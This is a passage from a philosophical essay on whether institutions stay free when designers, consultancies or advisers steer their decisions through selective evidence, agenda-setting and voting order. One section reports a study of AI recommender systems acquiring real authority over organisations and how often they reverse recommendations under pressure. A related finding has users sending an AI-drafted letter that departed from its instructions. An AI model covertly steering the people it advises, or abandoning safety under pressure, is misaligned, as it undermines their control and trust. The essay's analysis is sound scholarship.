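| Clearly unsafe pumps | 3 | 2 | 60 | 5 |

A defender of this view can account for Regulator X with little trouble. The designer matters a great deal, but only in cases where the panel thought either ruling was reasonable and something had to break the tie. Regulator X resembles Mary, who could live happily with either health plan.

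Regulator Y is a much harder case for this view. It responds to safety, since under either designer it approves 35 more of the safe pumps than of the unsafe ones. That is probably enough for Fischer and Ravizza's test, which requires only modest responsiveness. But changing the designer changes 55 approvals among the safe pumps and 55 among the unsafe ones. If Regulator Y endorses its motives and gives sensible reasons in every ruling, it will count as free under most of the tests in this section, even though its rulings depend more on who wrote the briefing than on whether the pump is safe.

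The defender could accept that verdict, but that kind of freedom is worth little to the patients who rely on the regulator. Or the defender could deny that Regulator Y had sound reasons, because an unrepresentative selection of evidence is a poor basis for a ruling even if every item is true. The second reply is more attractive, but it makes the soundness of a reason depend partly on what the designer left out, which no one could learn from the commissioners' feelings or the minutes.

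## The view that hidden steering removes freedom even when nobody feels it

Some philosophers would say that Regulator Y wasn't free, even though it gave sensible reasons for its rulings and noticed nothing wrong. Robert Kane distinguishes two ways of getting people to do what we want, in a 1996 passage reproduced in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna 2014). We can force or threaten them, so they know they are acting against their will. Or we can use *covert nonconstraining control*, arranging things so that they do what we want while feeling that they have made up their own minds.

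Kane's example is Walden Two, the community in B. F. Skinner's novel of that name. Its planners condition children to want only what they will be able to have or do. The adults are content, and nobody coerces or punishes them. They also have the desires they want to have, so they pass Harry Frankfurt's test for acting of one's own free will. Frazier, the founder, calls it "the freest place on earth". Kane thinks its citizens lack free will in a deeper sense, because their purposes came from the planners rather than from themselves.

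If Kane is right, the citizens' sense of freedom is no evidence that they are free, because the conditioning produces that sense along with the wants. But parents and schools also give children wants they never chose, so Kane needs a reason to treat Frazier differently. Kane's example is more extreme than the pump case, in which the consultancy didn't change the regulator's aims.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

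Incompatibilists, who think that nobody acts freely if prior causes fix everything that happens, accept the comparison with parents and schools and build an argument on it. Derk Pereboom's version has four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets all the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for acting freely: no irresistible desire drives him, he acts in character, he endorses the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons in a stable and sane pattern, and he can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.

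1. Neuroscientists created Plum and produce his mental states moment by moment, using something like radio. They give him the reasoning that leads to the murder.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They can't control him afterwards, but in his circumstances the programming makes the murder inevitable.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
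4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of physics fix everything, and he turned out equally selfish.

Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. Case 2 adds a delay between the scientists' work and the murder, which doesn't seem to matter. Case 3 replaces the scientists with more familiar causes, and Case 4 applies the same kind of causation to everything. If none of these changes could make Plum responsible, he isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom uses "responsible" to mean deserving blame simply for what one did, whether or not blaming has good effects.

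Alfred Mele's zygote argument (2006) needs only one case. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the present state of the universe, so she can work out which zygote would grow into someone who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote in a woman called Mary. It becomes Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man who, thirty years later, deliberates carefully and does what Diana planned. The argument runs:

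1. Ernie doesn't act freely, because of how Diana produced his zygote.
2. In a deterministic universe, no difference between Ernie's origin and anyone else's matters to whether they act freely.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely.

Diana never interferes with Ernie's thinking, so a critic can't object that she bypasses it. Mele himself is undecided about whether determinism rules out freedom.

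These arguments give only limited support to the case against the consultancy. If they succeed, an ordinary person in a deterministic world is just as unfree as Plum under remote control, and the pump regulator would be unfree with or without a consultancy. Anyone who thinks hidden steering takes away a freedom that institutions otherwise have must agree with Pereboom about Case 1 but disagree with him about Case 4.

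### Hard-line and soft-line replies

What McKenna calls a soft-line reply concedes that the manipulated Plum isn't free and looks for a difference between him and an ordinary person. Several philosophers think the scientists in Case 1 bypass Plum's agency altogether. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that Plum isn't even acting intentionally in Case 1, which is a more basic problem than lacking freedom. Others think the programmed Plum of Case 2 lacks the kind of personal history free agents need. In *The Soft-line Solution*, Demetriou prefers a soft-line reply because she thinks the alternative fails to address many plausible readings of Pereboom's cases.

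Pereboom has responded by changing the cases. In a later version of Case 1, the scientists intervene only once, pressing a button that makes Plum's reasoning more selfish just before he starts to think about what to do. This Plum looks more like an agent, but it is also less obvious that he is blameless. McKenna expects incompatibilists to keep answering soft-line replies this way, because whatever condition a compatibilist says Plum fails to meet, an incompatibilist can usually rewrite the story so that Plum meets it. The compatibilist could stop this only by showing that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free action, and McKenna sees no convincing way to show that.

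McKenna therefore takes a hard line and denies that Plum is clearly unfree even in Case 1. He starts from Case 4, where Plum had an ordinary moral education and can feel remorse, pride and resentment. A reader who is undecided about determinism should treat it as an open question whether Plum acts freely in that case. If Pereboom is right that the cases don't differ in any relevant way, it should be an open question in Case 1 too.

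Pereboom answers that an undecided reader may find Case 1 clearer than Case 4, as people often find an analogy clearer than the thing it illustrates, and so conclude that Plum isn't responsible in either. McKenna grants that this should move her somewhat towards incompatibilism, but adds that considering how much the manipulated Plum resembles an ordinary person should also make her less sure of her first reaction to Case 1.

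McKenna also draws on real life. He cites the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who points out that religious conversions, the birth of a child and hormonal changes can transform what people care about, and that we usually still treat those people as free. Mele objects that when people remain free after such changes, it is because they could accept or reject them. McKenna thinks many of the changes bypass that choice. His own example is Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She came to believe that life shouldn't be squandered, and she regards that experience as a source of her freedom. Pereboom accepts that most people would call Ann free, and counts this against his view.

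Ann's case is weaker evidence about designers, though. McKenna himself says that it differs from manipulation because nobody arranged it to shape her. If Ann discovered that a relative had deliberately exposed her to the worst of the treatment to give her these values, she might stop seeing the experience as a source of freedom.

Plum can feel equally free in all four cases, so he can't tell from the feeling which case he is in. Pereboom thinks the feeling is mistaken every time, at least if it is a feeling of having the freedom a person needs to deserve blame. McKenna thinks it could be accurate every time. On a soft-line reply, it can be accurate in Case 4 and mistaken in Case 1, so Plum would need to find out whether neuroscientists were involved before he could rely on it.

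### One true briefing, three accounts of manipulation

The neuroscientists rebuild a whole mind, while a consultancy usually changes a few beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the first global manipulation and the second ordinary manipulation, and notes that few philosophers have explored how the two are connected. Most accounts of ordinary manipulation don't depend on whether determinism is compatible with free will.

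Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to buy the insulin pump for every public hospital. Twenty sound studies have compared the pump with injections. Eleven found that it reduced emergencies, and nine found no benefit. The consultancy writes a briefing that accurately describes nine of the favourable studies and one of the unfavourable ones. A reader would think that 90% of the studies favoured the pump, when only 55% did. The ministry buys the pumps.

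**Robert Noggle** holds that manipulation works by leading the target into a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little. It can also be a choice against one's own better judgment, as when someone gives in to nagging. The officials wrongly believe that the evidence is nearly unanimous, which is a mistake of the first kind even if buying the pumps turns out to be right. Philosophers who define manipulation by faulty mental states disagree about whether the state must really be faulty or only faulty in the manipulator's opinion. This matters if the consultancy sincerely thinks the studies it left out are worthless.

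In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), **Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum** define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The consultancy's briefing is manipulative if the consultancy is counting on officials having no time to search for other studies. It may not be if a clerk could find all twenty studies in a public register in ten minutes. Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms people even when it serves their own goals, because it damages the process by which they decide.

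In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. On this definition, someone acts manipulatively if and only if they use some method to try to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. The consultancy meets this definition if it chose the studies only because they would work, and would have used a misleading photograph if that had worked better.

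Read literally, Klenk's definition doesn't cover some uses of selective evidence, because it mentions only reasons *for* what the manipulator wants. Suppose the consultancy takes great care to show the ministry nine genuine reasons to buy the pump, but leaves out the reasons against. The definition wouldn't count this as manipulation. Klenk could reply that the relevant reasons are the ones that remain after weighing both sides. But then most one-sided advocacy would count as manipulation, including much of what a barrister does in court.

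The verdicts differ more clearly if we vary what the consultancy does.

| What the consultancy does | Noggle: does it cause a mistake? | Susser and colleagues: is it hidden and exploitative? | Klenk: is it careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its aim and uses whatever will persuade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States on the cover that it represents the manufacturer and has left out unfavourable studies, but uses whatever will persuade | Only if the officials still overrate the evidence | No | Yes |
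| Hides its aim, wrongly believes that the omitted studies are worthless, and takes care to show the ministry good reasons to buy | Yes if the belief must really be faulty, no if the consultancy must think it faulty | Yes, if it exploits the officials' lack of time | No |
| Hides its aim and uses whatever will persuade, but an official happens to find the missing studies before the decision | No, it only tries to | No, it only tries to | Yes |

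Klenk uses cases like the last one against the view that manipulation must be hidden. The consultancy behaved the same way whether or not an official got lucky, so it seems strange that the official's luck should decide whether it acted manipulatively. The view could also make victims responsible for preventing their own manipulation. But Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and says his account covers only the first. It helps us decide whether to blame the consultancy. Whether the ministry chose freely also depends on what happened to the ministry, which Noggle's account covers more fully.

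A manipulated ministry might still have chosen freely. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically. Sarah Buss similarly argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy of some sort. This describes the ministry fairly well, since it chose its own goal of reducing emergencies and the consultancy left it less able to judge whether the pumps would help.

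### When the target is a ministry

Susser and colleagues mention attempts to manipulate institutions, such as the alleged attempt by Russian trolls to steer the American media in 2016. They then set institutions aside because they think the central worry in such cases is that somebody is manipulating individual people. That is often true, but a designer can also steer an institution without deceiving anyone in it.

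Sometimes the designer manipulates the members and leaves the procedure alone. Suppose five directors decide for the health ministry by majority vote. The consultancy gives three of them slanted briefings tailored to their interests. The finance director's briefing emphasizes savings, and the medical director's emphasizes patient stories. The ministry follows its rules exactly, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

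In other cases, the designer rigs the procedure while every member understands the facts. The pump regulator's commissioners could read every study, know one another's opinions and still grant a licence that most of them opposed, because they held the separate votes that the consultancy had proposed. The political scientist William Riker calls this heresthetic, or "structuring the world so you can win", and counts gerrymandering and poison-pill amendments as examples. The philosopher Claudia Mills prefers not to call it manipulation when someone changes a person's external situation without interfering with her mind.

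Mills's distinction is harder to apply to an institution. A voting rule is external to each commissioner but internal to the regulator, in the sense that it is part of how the regulator forms its judgments. Joseph Raz writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", and the consultancy arguably did this to the regulator without doing it to any commissioner. Klenk's account can classify the rigged vote as manipulative, because the consultancy didn't care whether the order of votes revealed any reasons to license the pump. Noggle's account is harder to apply, because it isn't clear what mistake the regulator made. Susser and colleagues' definition would apply only if the commissioners couldn't easily have worked out what the voting order would do.

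Joel Rudinow's example of a malingerer combines both methods. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. If asked, she would correctly say that the man had not fooled her, but the rules prevent her knowledge from affecting what the hospital does.

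Klenk borrows a wartime example from Krstić and Saville in which Japanese propagandists exploited what American soldiers believed about one another. They promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected, knowing that these soldiers wouldn't believe the promise but hoping that white soldiers wouldn't realise this. Even white soldiers who weren't racist might suspect that some of their white comrades were. The soldiers could no longer assume that nobody would defect. The army withdrew its African American units, so the propaganda succeeded even though the soldiers it addressed saw through it.

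Institutions also differ from Plum in having a written constitution and, usually, a written history. Plum can't look up who programmed him, but a ministry's staff can read its founding statute, rules of procedure, past amendments and contracts with consultancies. These records make a soft-line reply more useful for institutions than for individuals. If freedom depends on having the right kind of history, investigators can at least partly check whether a ministry has one, provided somebody recorded who proposed what.

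But institutions also resemble Ernie, because somebody created nearly all of them for a purpose. Governments have made central banks independent so that the banks would raise interest rates when elected politicians might not want to. If designing an agent to make certain decisions were enough to make it unfree, no central bank could set interest rates freely. Kane's requirement that free agents create their own purposes would also make most public bodies unfree, since a legislature usually sets their purposes.

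Anyone applying this view to institutions should probably distinguish open design from hidden design. Suppose two food agencies have the same statutory clause, which requires them to presume that any additive already on sale is safe. In one country, legislators debated the clause and explained why they wanted it. In the other, a sweetener manufacturer secretly drafted it to protect one product. The agencies might make identical rulings for years. But the first can take the clause's purpose into account, and can ask the legislature to change the clause if that purpose no longer makes sense. The second doesn't know the purpose, so it has less control over whether to keep making the same rulings, even though they may be no worse.

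### Whether the institution would take the decision back

Susser and colleagues observe that people who learn that someone has manipulated them "feel played", and hold that autonomous people must in principle be able to reflect on their motives and endorse them, even if they rarely do. These ideas suggest a *repudiation test*: an institution's decision wasn't free if the institution would repudiate it on learning how it came about.

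The test suits institutions quite well because it doesn't depend on how the officials felt at the time, and because institutions have formal ways of reversing decisions. A court can set aside a judgment that a party obtained by fraud, and a ministry can cancel a tender. The health ministry would probably reopen its purchase if it learned that the consultancy had left out ten studies, eight of them unfavourable.

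Many ordinary decisions would fail the test too. A ministry might withdraw a decision on learning that a director had misread a column of figures, that a strike had delayed the best bid, or that a budget rested on a typing error, though nobody had steered it. Suppose the ministry learned the full origins of 100 past decisions, 20 of which a hidden designer had arranged. It might withdraw 16 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80. The test would then classify 40 decisions as unfree, including 24 that no designer had arranged.

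A defender could narrow the test so that a decision fails only if the institution would repudiate it *because* somebody had secretly arranged it. This would exclude the typing error and a briefing that was one-sided by accident, even if it contained the same ten studies. But institutions can repudiate or keep decisions for bad reasons. A minister might drop a sensible policy on discovering that an opposition adviser had quietly suggested it, or keep a foolish one because cancelling it would be embarrassing.

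The narrower test also fails to detect the control that worries Kane most. The citizens of Walden Two could learn all about their conditioning and still approve of it, because it shaped the standards they would use to judge it. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness. If the consultancy had spent ten years training the ministry's analysts, they might look at the ten missing studies and agree that none was worth including.

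Repudiation is therefore better as evidence of unfreedom than as a definition of it, and it is more informative when an institution repudiates a decision than when it doesn't. Reopening a decision is also different from reversing it. If the health ministry reads all twenty studies, holds a new meeting and buys the pumps again, its second decision no longer depends on the consultancy's selection, but that doesn't show that the first one was free. If the consultancy could have slanted the briefing but chose to write a fair one, the ministry would have no hidden arrangement to discover, and the repudiation test would count its decision as free.

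## The view that the power to steer is enough to make an institution unfree

Suppose one consultancy has written every briefing the health ministry used for ten years, and every briefing was fair. The officials never had time to check them, so the consultancy could have slanted any of them and probably got the decision it wanted. The ministry's decisions would all pass the repudiation test, because nobody misled it. Republicans, in the political philosopher's sense, would still say the ministry wasn't free, because they think anyone who depends on another's goodwill is unfree, even if that goodwill is never withdrawn.

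Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. A kind master could let the slave do almost anything, but the slave still needed his permission. Prospect's *Just freedom* describes Pettit's example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald denies her nothing, but he has great power over her, and Pettit thinks we wouldn't call her free. In an interview with Persuasion, he gives the political example of the Stamp Act, which the British Parliament repealed in the 1760s while declaring that it had the right to impose such taxes on the American colonies whenever it wished. The colonists complained about the declaration even though Parliament had just repealed the tax.

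### Interference and the power to interfere

In Pettit's account, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He counts agenda-setting as removing options and manipulating someone's understanding as misrepresenting options. A designer that leaves a hospital trial off the list of options or hides the unfavourable studies therefore interferes. A designer *dominates* a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does.

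A party can be dominated without knowing about this power. Pettit says that someone who learns only afterwards that they were at another's mercy should conclude that they weren't fully free at the time. So a ministry can't infer from its contentment that nobody dominates it, since a kindly designer would give it nothing to complain about.

Pettit thinks the dominating party does need to know it has the power to interfere, because an agent can't use a power it is unaware of. Oddly, this means that the consultancy doesn't dominate the ministry while it wrongly believes a team of officials checks all its figures, but starts to once a consultant hears that the team doesn't exist, although nothing in the ministry has changed.

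Pettit's account needs some adjustment to apply to institutions. He assumes that if the domination of a collective matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals within it. He also thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens people's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. Licensing insulin pumps isn't a basic liberty of any commissioner, so a consultancy that controls the pump regulator's briefings doesn't make the commissioners unfree people. But the consultancy may still have unchecked power over patients, who can only buy what the regulator licenses. Focusing on this power seems the most natural way to extend Pettit's complaint to institutions, though it makes patients the main victims.

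Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the more basic wrong is being placed below another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit reads him, this happens only between individual people, and only if they notice the difference in power. A regulator can't be anyone's inferior in this sense, and commissioners who never notice the consultancy's power aren't its inferiors either. So feelings matter much more in Kolodny's account than in Pettit's.

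### What it takes to control a designer

A designer can keep its power without dominating anyone if something other than its own goodwill limits that power. Pettit mainly has laws in mind, but he allows that social norms and the prospect of ostracism can be enough. He also distinguishes limits that a constitution forces on officials from limits that officials merely ought to observe.

A code of ethics that the consultancy wrote and can rewrite would therefore not control it. A contract could control it fairly well by letting an outside auditor compare each briefing with all the available studies and by penalizing the consultancy for serious omissions. For this to work, the auditor must make the comparisons and the consultancy must not choose the auditor.

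The ministry's records show no steering effect over the ten years because the consultancy never tried to steer it. But suppose that, if the consultancy did try, the ministry would buy 85% of the products the consultancy favoured and 35% of those it opposed, a steering effect of 0.50. Republicans care about this hypothetical effect, which does not appear in any record of past decisions. On their view, if the auditor's checks would reduce it to 0.05, the ministry becomes freer on the day it signs the contract, even if its briefings and decisions stay the same.

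Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether citizens control their state well enough. People who lose out from a decision, such as those who learn that a prison will be built near their homes, should have good reason to think they were just unlucky. The state passes if its proper procedures would have produced the same decision without any hostility from officials, even if some officials were hostile. A similar test would work for the pump regulator. A manufacturer whose pump is rejected should have good reason to think the regulator would have rejected it whatever the consultancy wanted.

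It is less clear why unused power should matter in itself. Suppose one ministry has a 1% chance of getting a misleading briefing because a clerk sometimes loses files, and another has a 1% chance because its consultancy might decide to slant one. Pettit would say that both should worry about the risk, but that only the second is also under somebody's power. That extra complaint is easy to understand in Nora's case, but it is harder to say what it adds for a ministry, which probably has no feelings or dignity of its own. The second risk is worse, because the clerk loses files at random while the consultancy would save its one slanted briefing for the decision it cared about most, but this does not show that the power matters apart from the risk. For institutions, the republican view may be useful mostly as a warning that ten years of good behaviour are weak evidence of what a designer could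 do in the eleventh.

### Power that prevents complaints

Political scientists used to look for power in open disputes, as Robert Dahl did when he studied whose preferences prevailed in New Haven. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep disputes off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View*, Steven Lukes added a third dimension, in which the powerful shape people's perceptions and preferences so that no grievance arises. Lukes suggests that "the supreme exercise of power" is to get others to have the desires you want them to have, in a passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013).

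Suppose pump manufacturers pay for the regulator's training courses for fifteen years, and the courses treat hospital trials as a sign of timidity. Eventually no commissioner would vote for a trial. The consultancy then doesn't need to leave trials off the list of options, and the minutes record no dissent because nobody disagrees.

Lukes allows that such power can be hidden even from the people who have it, which is at least one way it differs from domination in Pettit's sense. If the manufacturers believed the courses were neutral, they could have this power over the regulator without dominating it.

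A common objection is that Lukes lets the theorist overrule everyone else. *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) reports critics' charge that he defines people's interests as, roughly, what they would want if nobody had power over them. Their stated preferences don't settle the matter, so the observer ends up naming their real interests. The commissioners might say that they have thought carefully about trials and still consider them a waste of time. If the theorist replies that the courses taught them to say this, nothing they could say would count against her view.

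The objection is serious when applied to a person's whole way of life, but it is weaker against institutions, which usually have written purposes. If the regulator's statute tells it to protect patients, a critic can ask whether refusing to hold trials protects patients, without claiming to know what the commissioners really want. She can also compare regulators. If eight out of ten regulators without such courses order trials, but only one out of ten with them does, the courses may well have influenced those decisions. Even then, the regulators that accepted the courses might have disliked trials already, and the comparison wouldn't show which group is right.

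An absence of complaints can also be misleading when nobody has reshaped people's preferences. The political scientist James Scott studied slaves, serfs and prisoners, and argued that they often pretend to consent in public while dissenting in private. Similarly, a commissioner may object to a decision in the corridor but not in the hearing, so the minutes record no dissent.

### Who decides when the head signs everything

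Economists can separate the right to decide from effective control over decisions without asking what anyone really wants. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the first *formal authority* and the second *real authority*. A company's board formally controls its top executives, but the executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

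Their model has a head, who holds formal authority, and an adviser. They can choose one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone studies them, and some are bad enough that neither person would pick one blindly. Studying gives the head a probability $E$ of learning what every project is worth, and gives the adviser a probability $e$. For each of them, raising this probability takes more effort the higher it already is.

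An informed head picks the project she likes best. An uninformed head approves whatever an informed adviser proposes, because his favourite project is still better for her than nothing and she could easily do worse by overruling him. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Suppose the head is busy and the adviser is diligent, so that $E = 0.2$ and $e = 0.9$.

| Who is informed | Probability | What happens |
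|---|---|---|
| The head, with or without the adviser | 0.20 | The head picks her favourite |
| Only the adviser | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | The head approves the adviser's favourite |
| Neither | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | They choose no project |

Out of 100 decisions, the adviser settles 72, the head settles 20, and 8 remain unsettled. The head signs all 100 files and can overrule the adviser on any of them. If an equally diligent adviser who wanted the opposite replaced him, and the head still found the proposals acceptable, the outcome would change in the same 72 cases, which is a steering effect of 0.72.

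Whether this hurts her depends on how far she and the adviser want the same things. Let $B$ be the value to her of her own favourite project, and $\alpha B$ the average value to her of his favourite, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Before subtracting the cost of studying, she can expect

$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth considering. One is worth $B$ to the head and the other is worth nothing to her, and $\alpha$ is the chance that she and the adviser prefer the same one. If $\alpha = 0.8$, the adviser chooses what she would have chosen herself in about 58 of the 72 cases he settles, and gets his way against her interests in only about 14.

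She could reasonably want this arrangement. If $B = 100$, she expects 20 + 57.6 = 77.6 with the adviser and only 20 without him. Even if $\alpha$ were 0.3, she would expect 41.6 with him. She also saves the time she would need to study every file.

A less obvious reason is that the adviser can be discouraged from studying if the head studies more. His work affects the outcome only when she is uninformed, so his reward for studying is proportional to $1-E$. Suppose his chance of being informed, $e$, is also proportional to $1-E$. If she triples $E$ from 0.2 to 0.6, $e$ falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Out of 100 decisions, she now settles 60, he settles 18, and 22 go unsettled. With $\alpha = 0.8$, she expects 60 + 14.4 = 74.4, down from 77.6, even ignoring the extra effort. With $\alpha = 0.3$, she expects 65.4 instead of 41.6, so studying more is much more worthwhile for her when the adviser's aims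 differ from hers.

Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that give subordinates more real authority, such as urgent deadlines and several superiors who must agree before intervening. They also find that, in one sense, the best-designed organisations always have an overloaded leader.

These results are evidence against treating every loss of real authority as a loss of freedom. The head in the model understands the arrangement and chooses it for good reasons, but a real ministry may know much less about how far its consultancy shares its aims. If it assumes that $\alpha$ is 0.8 when it is really 0.3, it will delegate too much and may take years to notice, because it rarely learns what the rejected projects would have been worth.

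### When an AI system proposes the options

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to organisations that get recommendations from commercial AI systems. Taejin Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign everything. The company that sells the system has already trained it towards values such as safety and honesty (alignment). An organisation can change its instructions but not this training.

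Park defines the *behavioural feasible set* as the range of recommendations that a system can realistically produce under these constraints. Let $p_0(x)$ be the mix of recommendations it gives when someone describes situation $x$ neutrally, and $p(x)$ the mix it gives after the organisation adds its own instructions or context. The feasible set is then

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \{\,p(x) : D_{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p_0(x)) \le \kappa(x)\,\}$$

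Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far one mix is from another, and $\kappa(x)$ is the furthest the organisation can move the system. Moving a system to even odds requires a $\kappa$ of at least 0.51 if it normally recommends an option 90% of the time, and at least 1.61 if 99% of the time. The organisation can't observe $\kappa$, so Park tested whether systems changed their recommendations under pressure.

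Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two defensible options. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Stopping fits the values that vendors train for, and continuing serves a legitimate business aim. Park presented each dilemma neutrally, then with pressure towards the business aim from shareholders, a financial crisis or competition. He collected 50 answers from each of four models in every condition, and counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the vendor-aligned option chose it less than half the time under pressure.

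| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the vendor-aligned option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

Neither GPT nor Claude reversed in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%.

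Park also had the two versions of Llama rank five groups in eight business decisions. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After alignment, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. The rankings were still about as far from equal weighting as before, so alignment changed which group came first most often without making the rankings neutral.

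The comparison between the two Llamas is good evidence that training changed the recommendations, but it makes the original model look more flexible than it was. In the ten dilemmas where the original favoured the vendor-aligned option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a small push was enough to reverse its preference. The mention of a financial crisis might not persuade a good human adviser to recommend running the factory either. Park deliberately kept his prompts simple, so the results don't establish his broader claim that better prompting can't solve the problem. The models were also small or low-cost, and no organisation acted on their advice.

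Advice can be rigid without being a form of domination, as in a safety manual. A vendor comes closer to dominating its customers if it can change the system's values in an update whenever it wants and they have no say. On Pettit's account, domination would also require the vendor to know that it could change their decisions this way.

### Whether every body that relies on experts is dominated

Courts depend on forensic laboratories, central banks on statisticians, and transport ministries on engineers. Any of these experts could mislead the people they advise, so the republican view may seem to imply that nearly every institution is unfree.

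Kolodny, drawing on Thomas Simpson, makes a broader version of this objection. Any group of people could join together to interfere with anyone, so everyone seems to be dominated all the time. Pettit answers that an agent's power to interfere is different from the possibility of such an agent coming to exist. Hostile racists in a café dominate a customer if they all know that the others would support them in driving the customer out, but not if they would support one another and none of them knows it. Similarly, ten independent consultancies don't dominate a ministry just because they could form a cartel. But this distinction doesn't protect a ministry with only one consultancy, because that consultancy already exists and knows what it can do.

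A more promising reply is that experts don't dominate an institution that can challenge or replace them. This fits Pettit's own remedies, which include divorce, strikes, lawsuits and the right to leave a country.

Replacing an adviser helps only if the new one would advise differently. In Park's study, GPT and Claude responded differently to pressure, so switching vendors could matter to some firms. But under neutral wording, both chose the vendor-aligned option in every answer to all 20 dilemmas, so a firm that switched would have received the same advice. Leaving can also become harder. Park suggests that firms will hand contested decisions to AI systems partly to avoid internal arguments, and may gradually lose the ability to settle such decisions themselves.

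A right to challenge advice isn't enough either. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the head can overrule her adviser without penalty, but he still settles 72% of the decisions because she doesn't know when to object. People may also let advice pass when they could reject it. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) found that when an AI assistant gave some participants a letter with a different request from the one in the assistant's instructions, 75% of them sent it.

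Somebody else, such as a rival manufacturer, could still make the challenge by reading all twenty studies of the insulin pump and appealing against the ministry's purchase. If the consultancy expects this, it has a reason to write a fair briefing, which makes the officials safer even if they notice nothing. Pettit makes a similar point about laws, which he compares to antibodies that protect people just by being there. But the prospect of a challenge gives no protection if the only losers are patients who have never heard of the missing studies, or if fifteen years of training courses have persuaded everyone that there is nothing to challenge.

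So the reply works for some institutions and not for others. A court that hears opposing experts from separate laboratories depends on both without being at the mercy of either. A ministry is still largely at the mercy of its only consultancy if replacing it would take two years and no rival bidder or auditor checks its briefings. Pettit can accept that this is a matter of degree, because he asks for adequate, not complete, security against interference. Officials in both institutions might feel equally free, since the institutions differ mostly in what outsiders know and can do.

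## How true evidence and fair votes can be arranged to produce a chosen result

Economists, political scientists and philosophers have worked out ways to steer even a careful institution by choosing the order of its votes, the tests it relies on, or the true results it hears about. A ministry that depends on one consultancy could be steered in these ways even if its officials rejected false statements, reasoned correctly about whatever they read, and settled disagreements by majority vote, though these precautions would defeat many bad advisers.

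### Why the last option wins

Suppose a ministry's purchasing committee must choose one of three insulin pumps, and its three members rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | B | C |
| Member 2 | B | C | A |
| Member 3 | C | A | B |

Two members out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever pump the committee buys, a majority would rather have had a different one. If the committee compares two pumps and then puts the winner against the third, there are three possibilities:

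- It starts with A against B. A wins, then loses to C.
- It starts with B against C. B wins, then loses to A.
- It starts with C against A. C wins, then loses to B.

The pump that enters last always wins, so a chair who wants C only has to suggest starting with A and B. Although everyone votes honestly on accurate information, the committee buys C exactly when the chair wants C, which is a steering effect of 1.

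Member 1 can see that A would lose to C, her least favourite, so she could try to outwit the chair by voting for B in the first round, and B would go on to beat C. But a chair who expects members to think ahead can start with B against C instead. Everyone then foresees that in the second round A would beat B but lose to C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between A and C, and C wins it. Voting strategically doesn't help the committee much if the chair knows its members will do it.

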